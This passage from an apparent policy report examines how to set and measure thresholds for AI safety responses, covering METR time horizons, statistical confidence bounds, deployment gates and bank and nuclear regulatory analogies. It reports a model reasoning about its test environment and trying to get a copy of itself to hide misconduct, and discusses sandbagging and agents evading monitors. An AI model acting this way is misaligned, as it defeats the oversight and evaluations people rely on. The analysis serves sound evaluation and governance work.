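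The choice of tasks made a bigger difference. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks but only 7 hours and 11 minutes on the ones that METR keeps private. Most of the gap came from a handful of public tasks in AI research engineering. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

METR also tried counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record but reduced the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. A developer whose model is near the threshold could therefore lower the model's horizon by making it more reliable on easy tasks.

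A more basic problem with the 24-hour threshold is that METR cannot reliably measure time horizons that long. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Many of the task lengths are also estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

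In March, when Opus 4.6 led with 12 hours, a threshold of 24 hours would have looked sensible, with room for one doubling. Two months later, the leading model was at the edge of what METR could measure. METR had more than doubled its number of long tasks in January, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

Other tests stop being useful just as fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that evaluations meant to challenge models for years become saturated within months. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, revised its Intelligence Index on 4 September, dropping a saturated science test and giving more weight to private tests, and revised it again three days later. A threshold of 50 on that index would have meant three different things within a week, so a rule has to name the version it uses.

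A numerical rule also needs someone who has agreed to run the test. METR doesn't promise to measure every model, and its tracker lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a time horizon.

### Weak elicitation and models that recognize tests

A model may fail a capability test because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor tools or too little time. Good elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do, is slow, and METR's process takes at least one to two weeks. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. After the main test, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens to work with.

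Evaluators do not always get the time they need. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for GPT-6 Astra and received four. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, says that 20 are often necessary. SecureBio had to narrow its assessment.

A developer bound by a capability threshold can benefit from a hurried test without falsifying anything, because such a test is more likely to produce a low score. Five of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared did not describe elicitation. A rule could set a minimum number of testing days and a token budget, and treat a model that was tested for less as if it had crossed the threshold.

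More time will not help if the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct.

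Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks to pursue long-term goals. But a developer might train a model to underperform on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably catch this with two methods. They could give the model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and use AI to search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform. Both methods require much more access than a few days with a finished model.

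### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. A score reflects both what people care about and other things that happen to affect it. Those other things may not matter much while nobody has a reason to influence the score itself. But when a decision depends on the score, changing them is often the easiest way to get the decision one wants.

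In AI, this usually means training towards the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A developer that trained its models on similar problems could raise its score considerably, perhaps without meaning to. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the same year that developers sometimes optimize for benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to real use. Artificial Analysis said it added private tests in September 2026 "to prevent gaming".

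The complaint in these examples is that scores are too high, because developers use them to sell models. But a response rule gives the developer a reason to want a low capability score. Given these opposing motives, an outsider may not be able to tell whether a score is too high or too low.

A high score on a safeguard test helps a developer sell a model and can also permit its release. Suppose a developer may release a model only if its protections stop 99% of a set of attacks. The easiest way to reach that score is to train the model on those attacks, but an attacker who tries something new may then succeed as often as before. The test therefore has to use attacks that the developer has not seen, and someone else has to write new ones for each model.

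### Counting incidents

One advantage of measuring incidents is that they are real events. Anthropic publishes figures that could be used to build such a measure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's AI agents made more than 1 billion decisions in research and engineering in August 2026, and that a monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month, before the agents could carry them out.

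A change in that rate would be hard to interpret. It would fall if the agents behaved better, but also if Anthropic made the monitor more lenient or the agents learned to evade it. It would halve if Anthropic doubled the number of harmless routine decisions. The rate also leaves out forbidden actions that the monitor missed. An evaluator could estimate the share it misses by secretly planting some. If the monitor blocked 990 of 1,000 planted actions, its estimated miss rate would be 1%. The miss rate measures the safeguard's performance and is more informative than the number of blocks.

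METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared such obvious incidents of misconduct by GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed much less misconduct, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to hide it. A rule that relaxes restrictions as recorded incidents decline could therefore reward a developer for failing to detect them.

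A rule can avoid most of these problems by counting only unmistakable events, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, which the victim can also report. But counting past events can't protect against a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens.

### A cap of 1% a month

For such harms, the AI Futures Project proposes to limit the estimated risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would require the weighted average of these estimates to stay below a cap, for example 1% a month.

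The group derives this figure from illustrative assumptions. It assumes that, at full speed, going from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats the best human experts at nearly everything would take 1.5 years and carry a 75% risk that AI irreversibly takes over. It also assumes that regulation could reduce this risk to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Spread over three companies, the 40% risk comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

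If each company takes exactly 1% of risk every month and the risks are independent, the total over m months is

1 − 0.99^(3m)

For 18 months this gives 42%, close to the group's target. But the cap is supposed to slow companies down, and if they took 36 months to make the same progress and used their full allowance throughout, the total would be 66%, not far below the 75% the group expects at full speed. A monthly cap therefore needs a second cap on the total.

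The group admits that 1% is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But the group doubts that companies could easily get even as low as 1% while AI changes so fast.

This is the only direct measure here of what people fear. A company could lower its number by withdrawing a misbehaving model or using a safer design, neither of which would count under a limit on speed. But two competent assessors may disagree widely. If one estimates 0.5% and the other 2%, the equally weighted average is 1.25%, and the company is over the cap. If the first assessor gets three quarters of the weight, the average is 0.875%, and the company is under it. The assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover has happened, which could be when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data center, or much later.

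Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could press for higher ones to punish a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run version the best regime but would begin with simpler measures. That order seems right, since nobody has yet shown that such estimates are accurate enough to base a release decision on.

### The speed of research and Anthropic's index

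Anthropic's threshold for a twofold acceleration depends on the speed of AI research, which outsiders can hardly measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out takes evidence from inside the companies. Even after METR had examined such evidence, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it’s hard to say exactly how much" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

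Anthropic has tried to produce a simpler number. Its R&D Automation Index grades the company's research and development work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. The research group Epoch AI designed the scale. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

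Such a steep rise shows that the index is sensitive at present levels. But the index measures how people and models divide the work, not how fast they do it. If Claude took over tasks that staff had done equally quickly, the index would rise even though research was no faster.

The grades also depend on the rater's judgment. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models grade them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3. A new version of Claude might grade more generously, and if it moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4, the index would rise from 26% to about 32%. Anthropic could check for this by having each new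 rater grade the old records again, and an outsider could grade a random sample by hand.

If the index triggered a response at a set level, say 30%, staff could also change it without misreporting anything. AL3 and AL4 differ partly in how closely a person directs the model, so a team could move a task down to AL3 by writing longer instructions while Claude did almost the same work. The index is useful as a published indicator, and other companies could copy it, but Anthropic should not tie a delay to it until someone else does the rating.

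### What speaks for counting days

A rule based on elapsed time needs no capability test. Anyone who knows when training ended can count 14 days, and the model's behavior in a test cannot change the count. The rule also cannot saturate, as a test can when models reach its maximum score.

The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version of Anthropic's wait, in which companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would probably get new models before the developer's own researchers did, and other people would have time to find the models' faults. As with if-then commitments, people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development have less reason to object, since an old model is almost as useful as a new one when progress is slow. The measure is simply the time since training finished, although applying the response still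 requires somebody to decide which uses count as research.

Elapsed time does not measure how dangerous a model is. A fixed wait delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and the end of the wait is no evidence that anyone has made the model safer. The wait can still be valuable if the developer uses it. Anthropic told investors and the public in November that postponing its next training run had helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues, The Straits Times reported, although that figure does not show how many remain. That postponement was for at least six weeks, however. A 14-day wait contains ten working days, half of what AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs, so it could end before outside testers knew whether the model was dangerous.

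## Setting the number and allowing for measurement error

A count of days has almost no measurement error, but most other measures have some, and a rule that ignores it leaves room to argue about the result. Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that can pass at least 50% of a class of dangerous tasks. It draws 100 tasks at random from the class, and its new model passes 45. Whether the developer may release the model depends on which statistic the rule compares with 50%, how large a margin the rule requires, and how often the developer may run the test.

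### Where the 50% comes from

The drafter could derive the threshold from a model of the harm. Suppose four groups a year try to make a certain weapon and each has to get through three stages. The AI gets a group through any one stage with probability q, and 2% of finished weapons cause a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes per year is

4 × q³ × 0.02

If the drafter will accept at most 0.01, q can be at most 50%. With eight groups the threshold would be 40%, and with forty it would be 23%. These inputs are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but critics of such a threshold can see which assumption they disagree with. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance, favors limits of this kind and gives the example of a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have happened without AI.

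Developers have relied more on expert judgement. They usually start from threat models, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as plausible pathways to severe harm, and then describe a worrying level of capability in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) also gave a number. A model would count as showing early signs of autonomous replication if it had a "50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks. Anthropic consulted the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) when developing the tests. IAPS objects that the version of this threshold used for Claude 3 is difficult to express as a risk to society.

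A third option is to start from what models can already do. For training compute, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares limits above, at and below the current frontier. A limit above the frontier allows capabilities that nobody can predict well, and models at the frontier may already be dangerous. A limit below it is the most cautious but may burden developers of harmless models. The EU's code of practice requires developers to define at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached.

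Any comparison with existing technology also needs a fixed date. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. In 2023 Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline, because otherwise each company's dangerous release would make the next release look acceptable.

### The estimate or the bound

A rule based on how many tasks a model passes must define a pass. For Claude 3, Anthropic counted an autonomy task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one in ten attempts. By this definition, a model that solves every task 10% of the time has a pass rate of 100%, although its average success rate is 10%. The pass rate seems more relevant when an attacker can easily try again.

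In the example, the model's estimated pass rate is 45%, so a rule based on the estimate does not trigger. But another 100 tasks from the same class could easily have produced 40 passes or 52. The Wilson interval is a common way to express this uncertainty. For an observed pass rate p̂ on n tasks, it runs between

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 45 passes in 100, the interval runs from about 36% to 55%. A rule that compares the upper bound with 50% therefore triggers.

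For a threshold of 50%, the upper bound stays below the threshold only if the observed pass rate is below 0.5 − 0.98/√n. With 100 tasks this is 40.2%, so a model can pass at most 40 without triggering the response. The maximum is 180 passes (45%) with 400 tasks and 469 (46.9%) with 1,000. Developers have to specify the formula in the rule, because the more conservative Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound of 50.3% for 40 passes out of 100, instead of 49.8%.

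The two rules make different mistakes. The table gives the chance that each one triggers, depending on the model's true pass rate:

| True pass rate | Estimate, 100 tasks | Upper bound, 100 tasks | Estimate, 400 tasks | Upper bound, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 46% | Under 1% | 2% |
| 45% | 18% | 82% | 3% | 48% |
| 50% | 54% | 97% | 52% | 97% |
| 55% | 87% | Over 99% | 98% | Over 99% |

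Triggering is a false alarm in the first two rows, and not triggering is a missed case in the last two. The estimate rule misses nearly half of the models that are exactly at the threshold, and a larger test does not help. The upper-bound rule rarely misses such a model, but it holds back 82% of models whose true rate is 45% when the test has 100 tasks, and 11% when it has 1,000.

The rules also give developers different incentives when choosing the size of a test. Under the estimate rule, a model with a true rate of 55% avoids triggering the rule 13% of the time when the test has 100 tasks and 31% of the time when it has 25, so a developer with a dangerous model gains from a small test. Under the upper-bound rule, a model tested on 25 tasks can succeed on at most 7 without triggering the rule, so a developer that believes its model is safe has to pay for a test large enough to show it.

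Each rule implies a judgment about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. If every true pass rate seemed equally likely before testing, then after 45 passes in 100 there is about a 16% chance that the true rate is 50% or more. Holding the model back is then worthwhile if a missed case is at least five times as bad as a false alarm. The estimate rule triggers at 50 passes, when the chance is 50%, which implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. The upper-bound rule triggers at 41 passes, when the chance is about 3.7%, which makes sense only if a missed case is roughly 26 times as bad. That ratio does not seem extreme if the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but it probably is if the danger is poor tax advice.

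All of this assumes the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five near-copies, and the model always passes or fails a whole group together, the test has only 20 independent results. The model could then pass at most five groups, or 25 tasks, without triggering the upper-bound rule.

Anthropic once had a non-numerical version of the upper-bound rule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The policy did not specify how far below was enough.

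### A margin for growth

A test measures what a model can do at the time of the test. Before the next test, the developer may train the model further, or users may find better ways to draw out its capabilities. The limit set for the test therefore needs to be lower than the capability level the developer wants to avoid.

How much lower depends on how fast models improve. Suppose that the odds of success (the pass rate divided by the failure rate) double every D months. On METR's curve, with β = 1, this is what happens when the time horizon doubles. If the next test is m months away, the true pass rate today must be below

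1 / (1 + 2^(m/D))

to stay under 50% until then. With a doubling time of four months, a model with a true rate of 45% would reach 50% in about five weeks. The last column of the table combines this margin with the upper-bound rule:

| Time to next test | Highest safe true rate | Most passes allowed in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 50% | 40 |
| 1 month | 46% | 35 |
| 3 months | 37% | 27 |
| 6 months | 26% | 17 |

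A developer that tests monthly may therefore release models with twice as many passes as one that tests every six months. But the margin is reliable only if the assumed growth rate is right. If the doubling time were two months, a developer testing every three months would need the margin set for six-monthly testing. Progress also jumps when a new model arrives, so the rule should require developers to test each new model as well as testing at fixed intervals.

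Anthropic's 2025 policy triggered a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully assessed model or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in the company's own example, a fourfold increase would take about 7.6 months, so the six-month trigger would come first. If it grew 81-fold a year, which is twice the exponential rate, the fourfold increase would take 3.8 months and come first.

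That policy also asked staff for an informal forecast of how the model would do on the same tasks at the next round of testing. If a model was "just barely below" a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less than the usual fourfold growth before stronger safeguards were in place. This provision was sensible, but it was optional and the policy set no number for it.

The wording of an interval can cause disputes too. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic complained that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, rather than to run the full assessment at least every six months. Someone replying on the same page saw no difference between the two. The critic also argued that a report on Claude 3 Opus had treated a real threshold as a mere warning line, which the person replying called a difference in terminology. Developers can prevent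 both disputes by writing "at least every six months" and giving the warning level and the threshold separate numbers.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that are meant to flag when a model may reach a dangerous capability level before the next risk assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the framework for not explaining the "safety buffer" behind these thresholds or what determines how often the tests run. The paper also warns against waiting for a noticeable jump in capability before testing, since by then the jump may be too large for the safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison address the timing of tests in some way.

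Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added a deadline for models used only inside the company. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow determination delays the analysis.

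Anthropic no longer names its tests in advance, but a developer in that position can still set the confidence level, the growth formula and the maximum interval before it knows which tasks it will use.

### Looking more than once

Medical researchers have long dealt with the problem of repeated tests. A trial may last for years, and if one treatment is clearly better, patients should not have to keep receiving the worse one. Statisticians therefore look at the results along the way, but every look gives chance another opportunity to produce a striking result. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers declare success the first time the result is significant at the 5% level. With one look, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five, they have about a 14% chance. (Five separate trials would give 23%, but each look at the same trial includes the data from earlier looks.)

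In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that keeps the overall chance at 5%. For five equally spaced looks, it requires:

| Look | Test statistic needed | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The boundary makes it very hard to stop at the first look, when there is little data, and makes the final test almost as easy to pass as it would be without earlier looks.

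In many large drug trials, an independent data monitoring committee compares the treatment groups while the trial is still running. Its members are typically doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug. The sponsor and the doctors treating the patients normally can't see these comparisons, because knowing the trend might change how they run the trial. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

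Committees usually treat the boundaries as guidelines, because a boundary covers only one outcome. A drug might cross it while causing serious side effects, or another trial might have just reported the opposite result. The records may also be incomplete, and trials that stop early tend to exaggerate a drug's benefit. Continuing a trial after it crosses the boundary does not raise the chance of a false success, but declaring success without reaching the boundary does. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The people who exercise this discretion gain nothing from an early launch.

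An AI developer that copied the O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have to decide which error to guard against. If it applied the boundary to the decision to hold a model back, it could do so after an early test only on overwhelming evidence of danger. That would be a mistake where a false alarm delays release by a few weeks but a missed danger does irreversible harm. In that case, the strict boundary should apply to the decision to release.

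Without such a boundary, a developer can repeat a test until it likes the result. Suppose a model's true pass rate is exactly 50%, and the developer may run up to five tests, each with 100 fresh tasks, and release the model the first time it passes 40 or fewer. The chance of release rises from 3% with one test to 13% with five. If the developer instead had to hold the model back whenever it passed 41 or more tasks in any of the five tests, a model with a true pass rate of 40% would be held back about 95% of the time. A better rule would require the developer to count every test it starts, pool the results, and widen the interval to allow for the number of times it checks them.

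### Confidence bounds in deployment gates

Some recent proposals turn these ideas into a gate, a formal check that a system must pass before deployment. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes scoring each system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. In safety-critical uses, the lower confidence bound of every score would have to exceed its threshold. The paper aims to provide a specification and lists no experiment among its contributions. Its formula defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm but requires that score to be high, so a more dangerous system would pass more easily unless the scale is reversed.

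Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did test their gate, in *READY or Not*. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that sells AI data and evaluation services. Sixteen AI systems audited patient records, and each sent the cases it was least confident about to a human reviewer. The lower 95% confidence bound on the combined accuracy of AI and reviewer had to be at least 76%. The researchers chose each system's confidence cutoff using 375 past cases and tested it on another 375.

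GLM-5.2 was right in an estimated 76.2% of cases, enough to pass a rule based on the estimate, but it failed because the rule used the lower bound, which was 72.5%. The other fifteen systems qualified, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every case to a human. A cutoff chosen because it did well on one set of cases tends to do worse on the next. The researchers had required each system to beat its target by five percentage points on the first set. Across the range of targets they tried, 95% of the cutoffs qualified with this margin and only 46% without it.

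The bound does not cover uncertainty about how often human reviewers are right. Chatrath and colleagues assumed a rate of 90% without measuring it, and GPT-5.6 Luna would have failed if the rate were below 89%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment gate for failures that have not yet appeared. A developer can fix a failure it has seen, so the method estimates the chance that the next session will produce a new kind of failure. Testing stops once an upper bound on that chance falls below a threshold, and the developer can check the bound after every session without weakening the guarantee.

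The method resembles a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is already below the threshold. In a simplified version with a threshold of 10%, the bettor starts with $1 and stakes half of the current total on each session. The total grows by 5% if no new kind of failure appears and falls by 45% if one does. If the chance of a new kind were still above 10%, the bettor would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the developer may stop at $20 with 95% confidence. Reaching $20 takes 62 sessions without a new kind of failure, and each new kind wipes out the gains from about 12 sessions. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points because early sessions usually turn up many new kinds of failure.

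Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures an AI judge had identified. With a 10% threshold, testing took an average of 3,045 sessions when every label was correct. A version that relied partly on cheaper, imperfect labels needed only 896 checked labels but 8,943 sessions. The bound ignores severity, so a new way to misname a file counts as much as a new way to delete a database. The method therefore suits ordinary products better than it suits catastrophic risks.

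They also proved that if the true chance is only just below the threshold, no valid method is guaranteed to stop within a fixed time. Similarly, in the running example, a developer whose model has a true pass rate of 49% would need about 9,600 tasks for an even chance of avoiding the response.

The two teams' experiments show that the calculations can work on past data. Neither team used its experiment to decide a live release, so the results don't show that a company would accept the answer with a launch date approaching.

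A gate can also control missed cases by never releasing anything. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) gives a limit on how much a better rule can improve on that. The chance of releasing a good system is at most the permitted chance of releasing a bad one plus a measure, from 0 to 1, of how differently good and bad systems behave in the test. If that measure is 0.3 and the rule permits a 5% chance of a false release, it can release good systems at most 35% of the time. Changing the threshold can't raise that limit, so the developer needs a more informative test to release good systems more often at the same false-release rate.

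Some gates have a third outcome for unclear results. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) fixes its decision rule in advance and allows three verdicts, so a small number of results does not automatically count as success or failure. *AgentAssay* (2026) sends inconclusive results to a human, who may still approve deployment. In the running example, 40 passes or fewer would permit release, and 60 or more would put even the lower bound above 50%. Results from 41 to 59, including 45, would be inconclusive.

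For a dangerous capability, sending the result to a manager would restore the discretion that the rule was supposed to remove. The rule could instead hold the model back while the developer runs a larger test. If the developer adds 300 tasks and the pass rate stays at 45%, the model has passed 180 of 400, which would be just few enough to allow deployment if the developer had checked the results only once. But this is the second check, and if the rule divides the permitted error equally between the two, the limit is 177 passes and the developer still has to hold the model back.

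## Writing the response, the exceptions and the amendment procedure

A rule that requires a developer to hold a model back after a certain test result must also specify how far the restriction goes, how soon it starts, who can lift it and what ends it. American bank supervisors and the American nuclear regulator have had written answers to these questions for decades. Both respond more severely as the numbers get worse, and official reviews describe how each system performed under strain.

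### Bank capital

Until 1991, American supervisors could largely choose how to treat a weak bank. *Bank Supervision*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. Banks with capital problems were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. GAO recommended a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to particular unsafe practices.

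Congress adopted a ladder that December, known as Prompt Corrective Action, but tied it to capital instead. A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. The ratios below are those in force in June 2026 and come from *Capital measures and capital category definitions* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. The responses come mainly from the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*.

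| Category | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, limits on growth, approval for acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares, and no executive bonuses without approval |
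| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | – | A receiver within 90 days, unless two agencies agree on something better |

Supervisors also use other ratios, and failing any one of them is enough to make a bank undercapitalized.

A receiver takes over a bank to sell it or wind it up. After 90 days, the bank's supervisor needs the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, to do anything other than appoint a receiver, and must document why the alternative is better. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the supervisor makes it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so, the supervisor must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that the heads of both agencies certify as viable and that has positive net worth,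 is following its plan, has sound or improving earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined how the ladder performed in the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the bottom three categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had recovered. A further 25 banks failed without entering the bottom three categories.

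The ladder was supposed to reduce losses from bank failures, but the median loss was 27.7% of assets for banks that had been on it and 29.1% for those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, the ladder seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. The comparison leaves out any bank that survived for this reason, so it may understate the ladder's benefit a little. But once a bank had fallen into the bottom categories, the required steps did little to protect the fund.

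They mostly came too late. A bank's loans usually go bad well before its capital falls, and nearly half of the failures came after two quarters or less in the bottom categories. The law generally gives a bank 45 days to submit a plan and its supervisor 60 days to judge it, so these two steps alone could take 105 of the roughly 180 days in two quarters. In 40% of the failures that went through the process, the first action under the ladder came when the bank was already significantly or critically undercapitalized.

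Supervisors had usually identified troubled banks early. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a watch list in their last two years, typically 631 days before they failed. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Leaving action to supervisors' discretion had therefore failed too, and GAO recommended that regulators consider more triggers. Bad loans were an obvious candidate, since an increase of one standard deviation in them raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%.

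Silicon Valley Bank later failed without first dropping out of the top capital category. At the end of 2022 its leverage ratio was about 8%, well within that category. But it owned long-term bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. Because it planned to hold them to maturity, accounting rules let it leave roughly $15 billion of those losses out of its capital, nearly as much as its total equity. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss on other bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

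A 90-day deadline doesn't help when a bank fails in two days. A trigger based on bad loans would not have caught this failure either, because the bank's loans were mostly sound. It was vulnerable to interest rates and to large depositors whose money was mostly uninsured. The Federal Reserve counted 31 open supervisory findings against the bank when it failed, but nothing in the ladder required a response when unresolved findings accumulated.

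### The nuclear regulator's color code

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does combine indicators with findings. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, plant operators report a set of performance indicators every quarter and inspectors add what they have found. Each result gets a color. For example, an operator with more than 3 unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation moves from green to white. Above 6 the indicator is yellow, and above 25 it is red. For many inspection findings, NRC staff estimate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

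| Color | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The NRC then looks up the response in a table called the action matrix. A plant with only green results gets normal inspections. A white result leads to an extra inspection into the cause. A yellow result, or several whites in the same area, leads to a broader inspection. A red result or repeated yellows lead to a review of the whole plant. The NRC does not allow a plant in the last column of the matrix to run. Staff who want to depart from the matrix need approval from the agency's most senior staff official.

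This design is better than a ladder with one measure because it rates a faulty pump and a badly trained crew on the same scale. That scale depends on decades of work estimating how reactors fail. AI developers could copy the matrix, but they can't yet copy the scale because they have no comparable estimates.

Even so, the indicators did not detect one of the most serious faults in an American reactor in decades. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's performance indicators were green. One of them tracked coolant leaks, but this leak was within the permitted limit.

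Another sign was that rust clogged the filters on radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to change them every day or two, but no indicator tracked how often they did so. The NRC later rated the corrosion red. The green indicators at Davis-Besse meant only that nothing they measured had gone wrong, and a developer should read a low score on a dangerous-capability test the same way. This is a reason to let inspectors' findings trigger a response too, as the matrix does, although the inspectors at Davis-Besse also missed the significance of what they saw.

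### Starting and stopping the response

A drafter can choose between one response and a series of graded ones. Grading makes each step easier to obey. In the earlier example, where the full response cost 30, a breach cost 20 in reputation and outsiders detected half of all breaches, the developer needed a bond of 40. If the rule splits the response into three steps that cost 10 each, a developer that shades its score to avoid the next step saves only 10. The necessary bond is

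10/0.5 − 20 = 0

This assumes that outsiders would think as badly of a small breach as of a large one, which is generous. It also assumes that models move up one step at a time. A new model may go straight to the top step, as many banks did, and its developer then faces the full cost of 30. Each step therefore has to include all the responses from the steps below it, and the developer has to prepare the top step's response before any model reaches that step.

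Some safety frameworks already have two steps. In the passages that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its High level, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. Neither passage gives a deadline.

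The next choice is whether the response takes effect automatically or needs a decision. American bank law combines several approaches. It automatically bars a bank from paying a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. If a bank is significantly undercapitalized, the supervisor must require it to issue new shares or merge, restrict its dealings with affiliates and limit the interest it pays on deposits, unless the supervisor determines that a given step would not help. The supervisor may also choose to dismiss directors.

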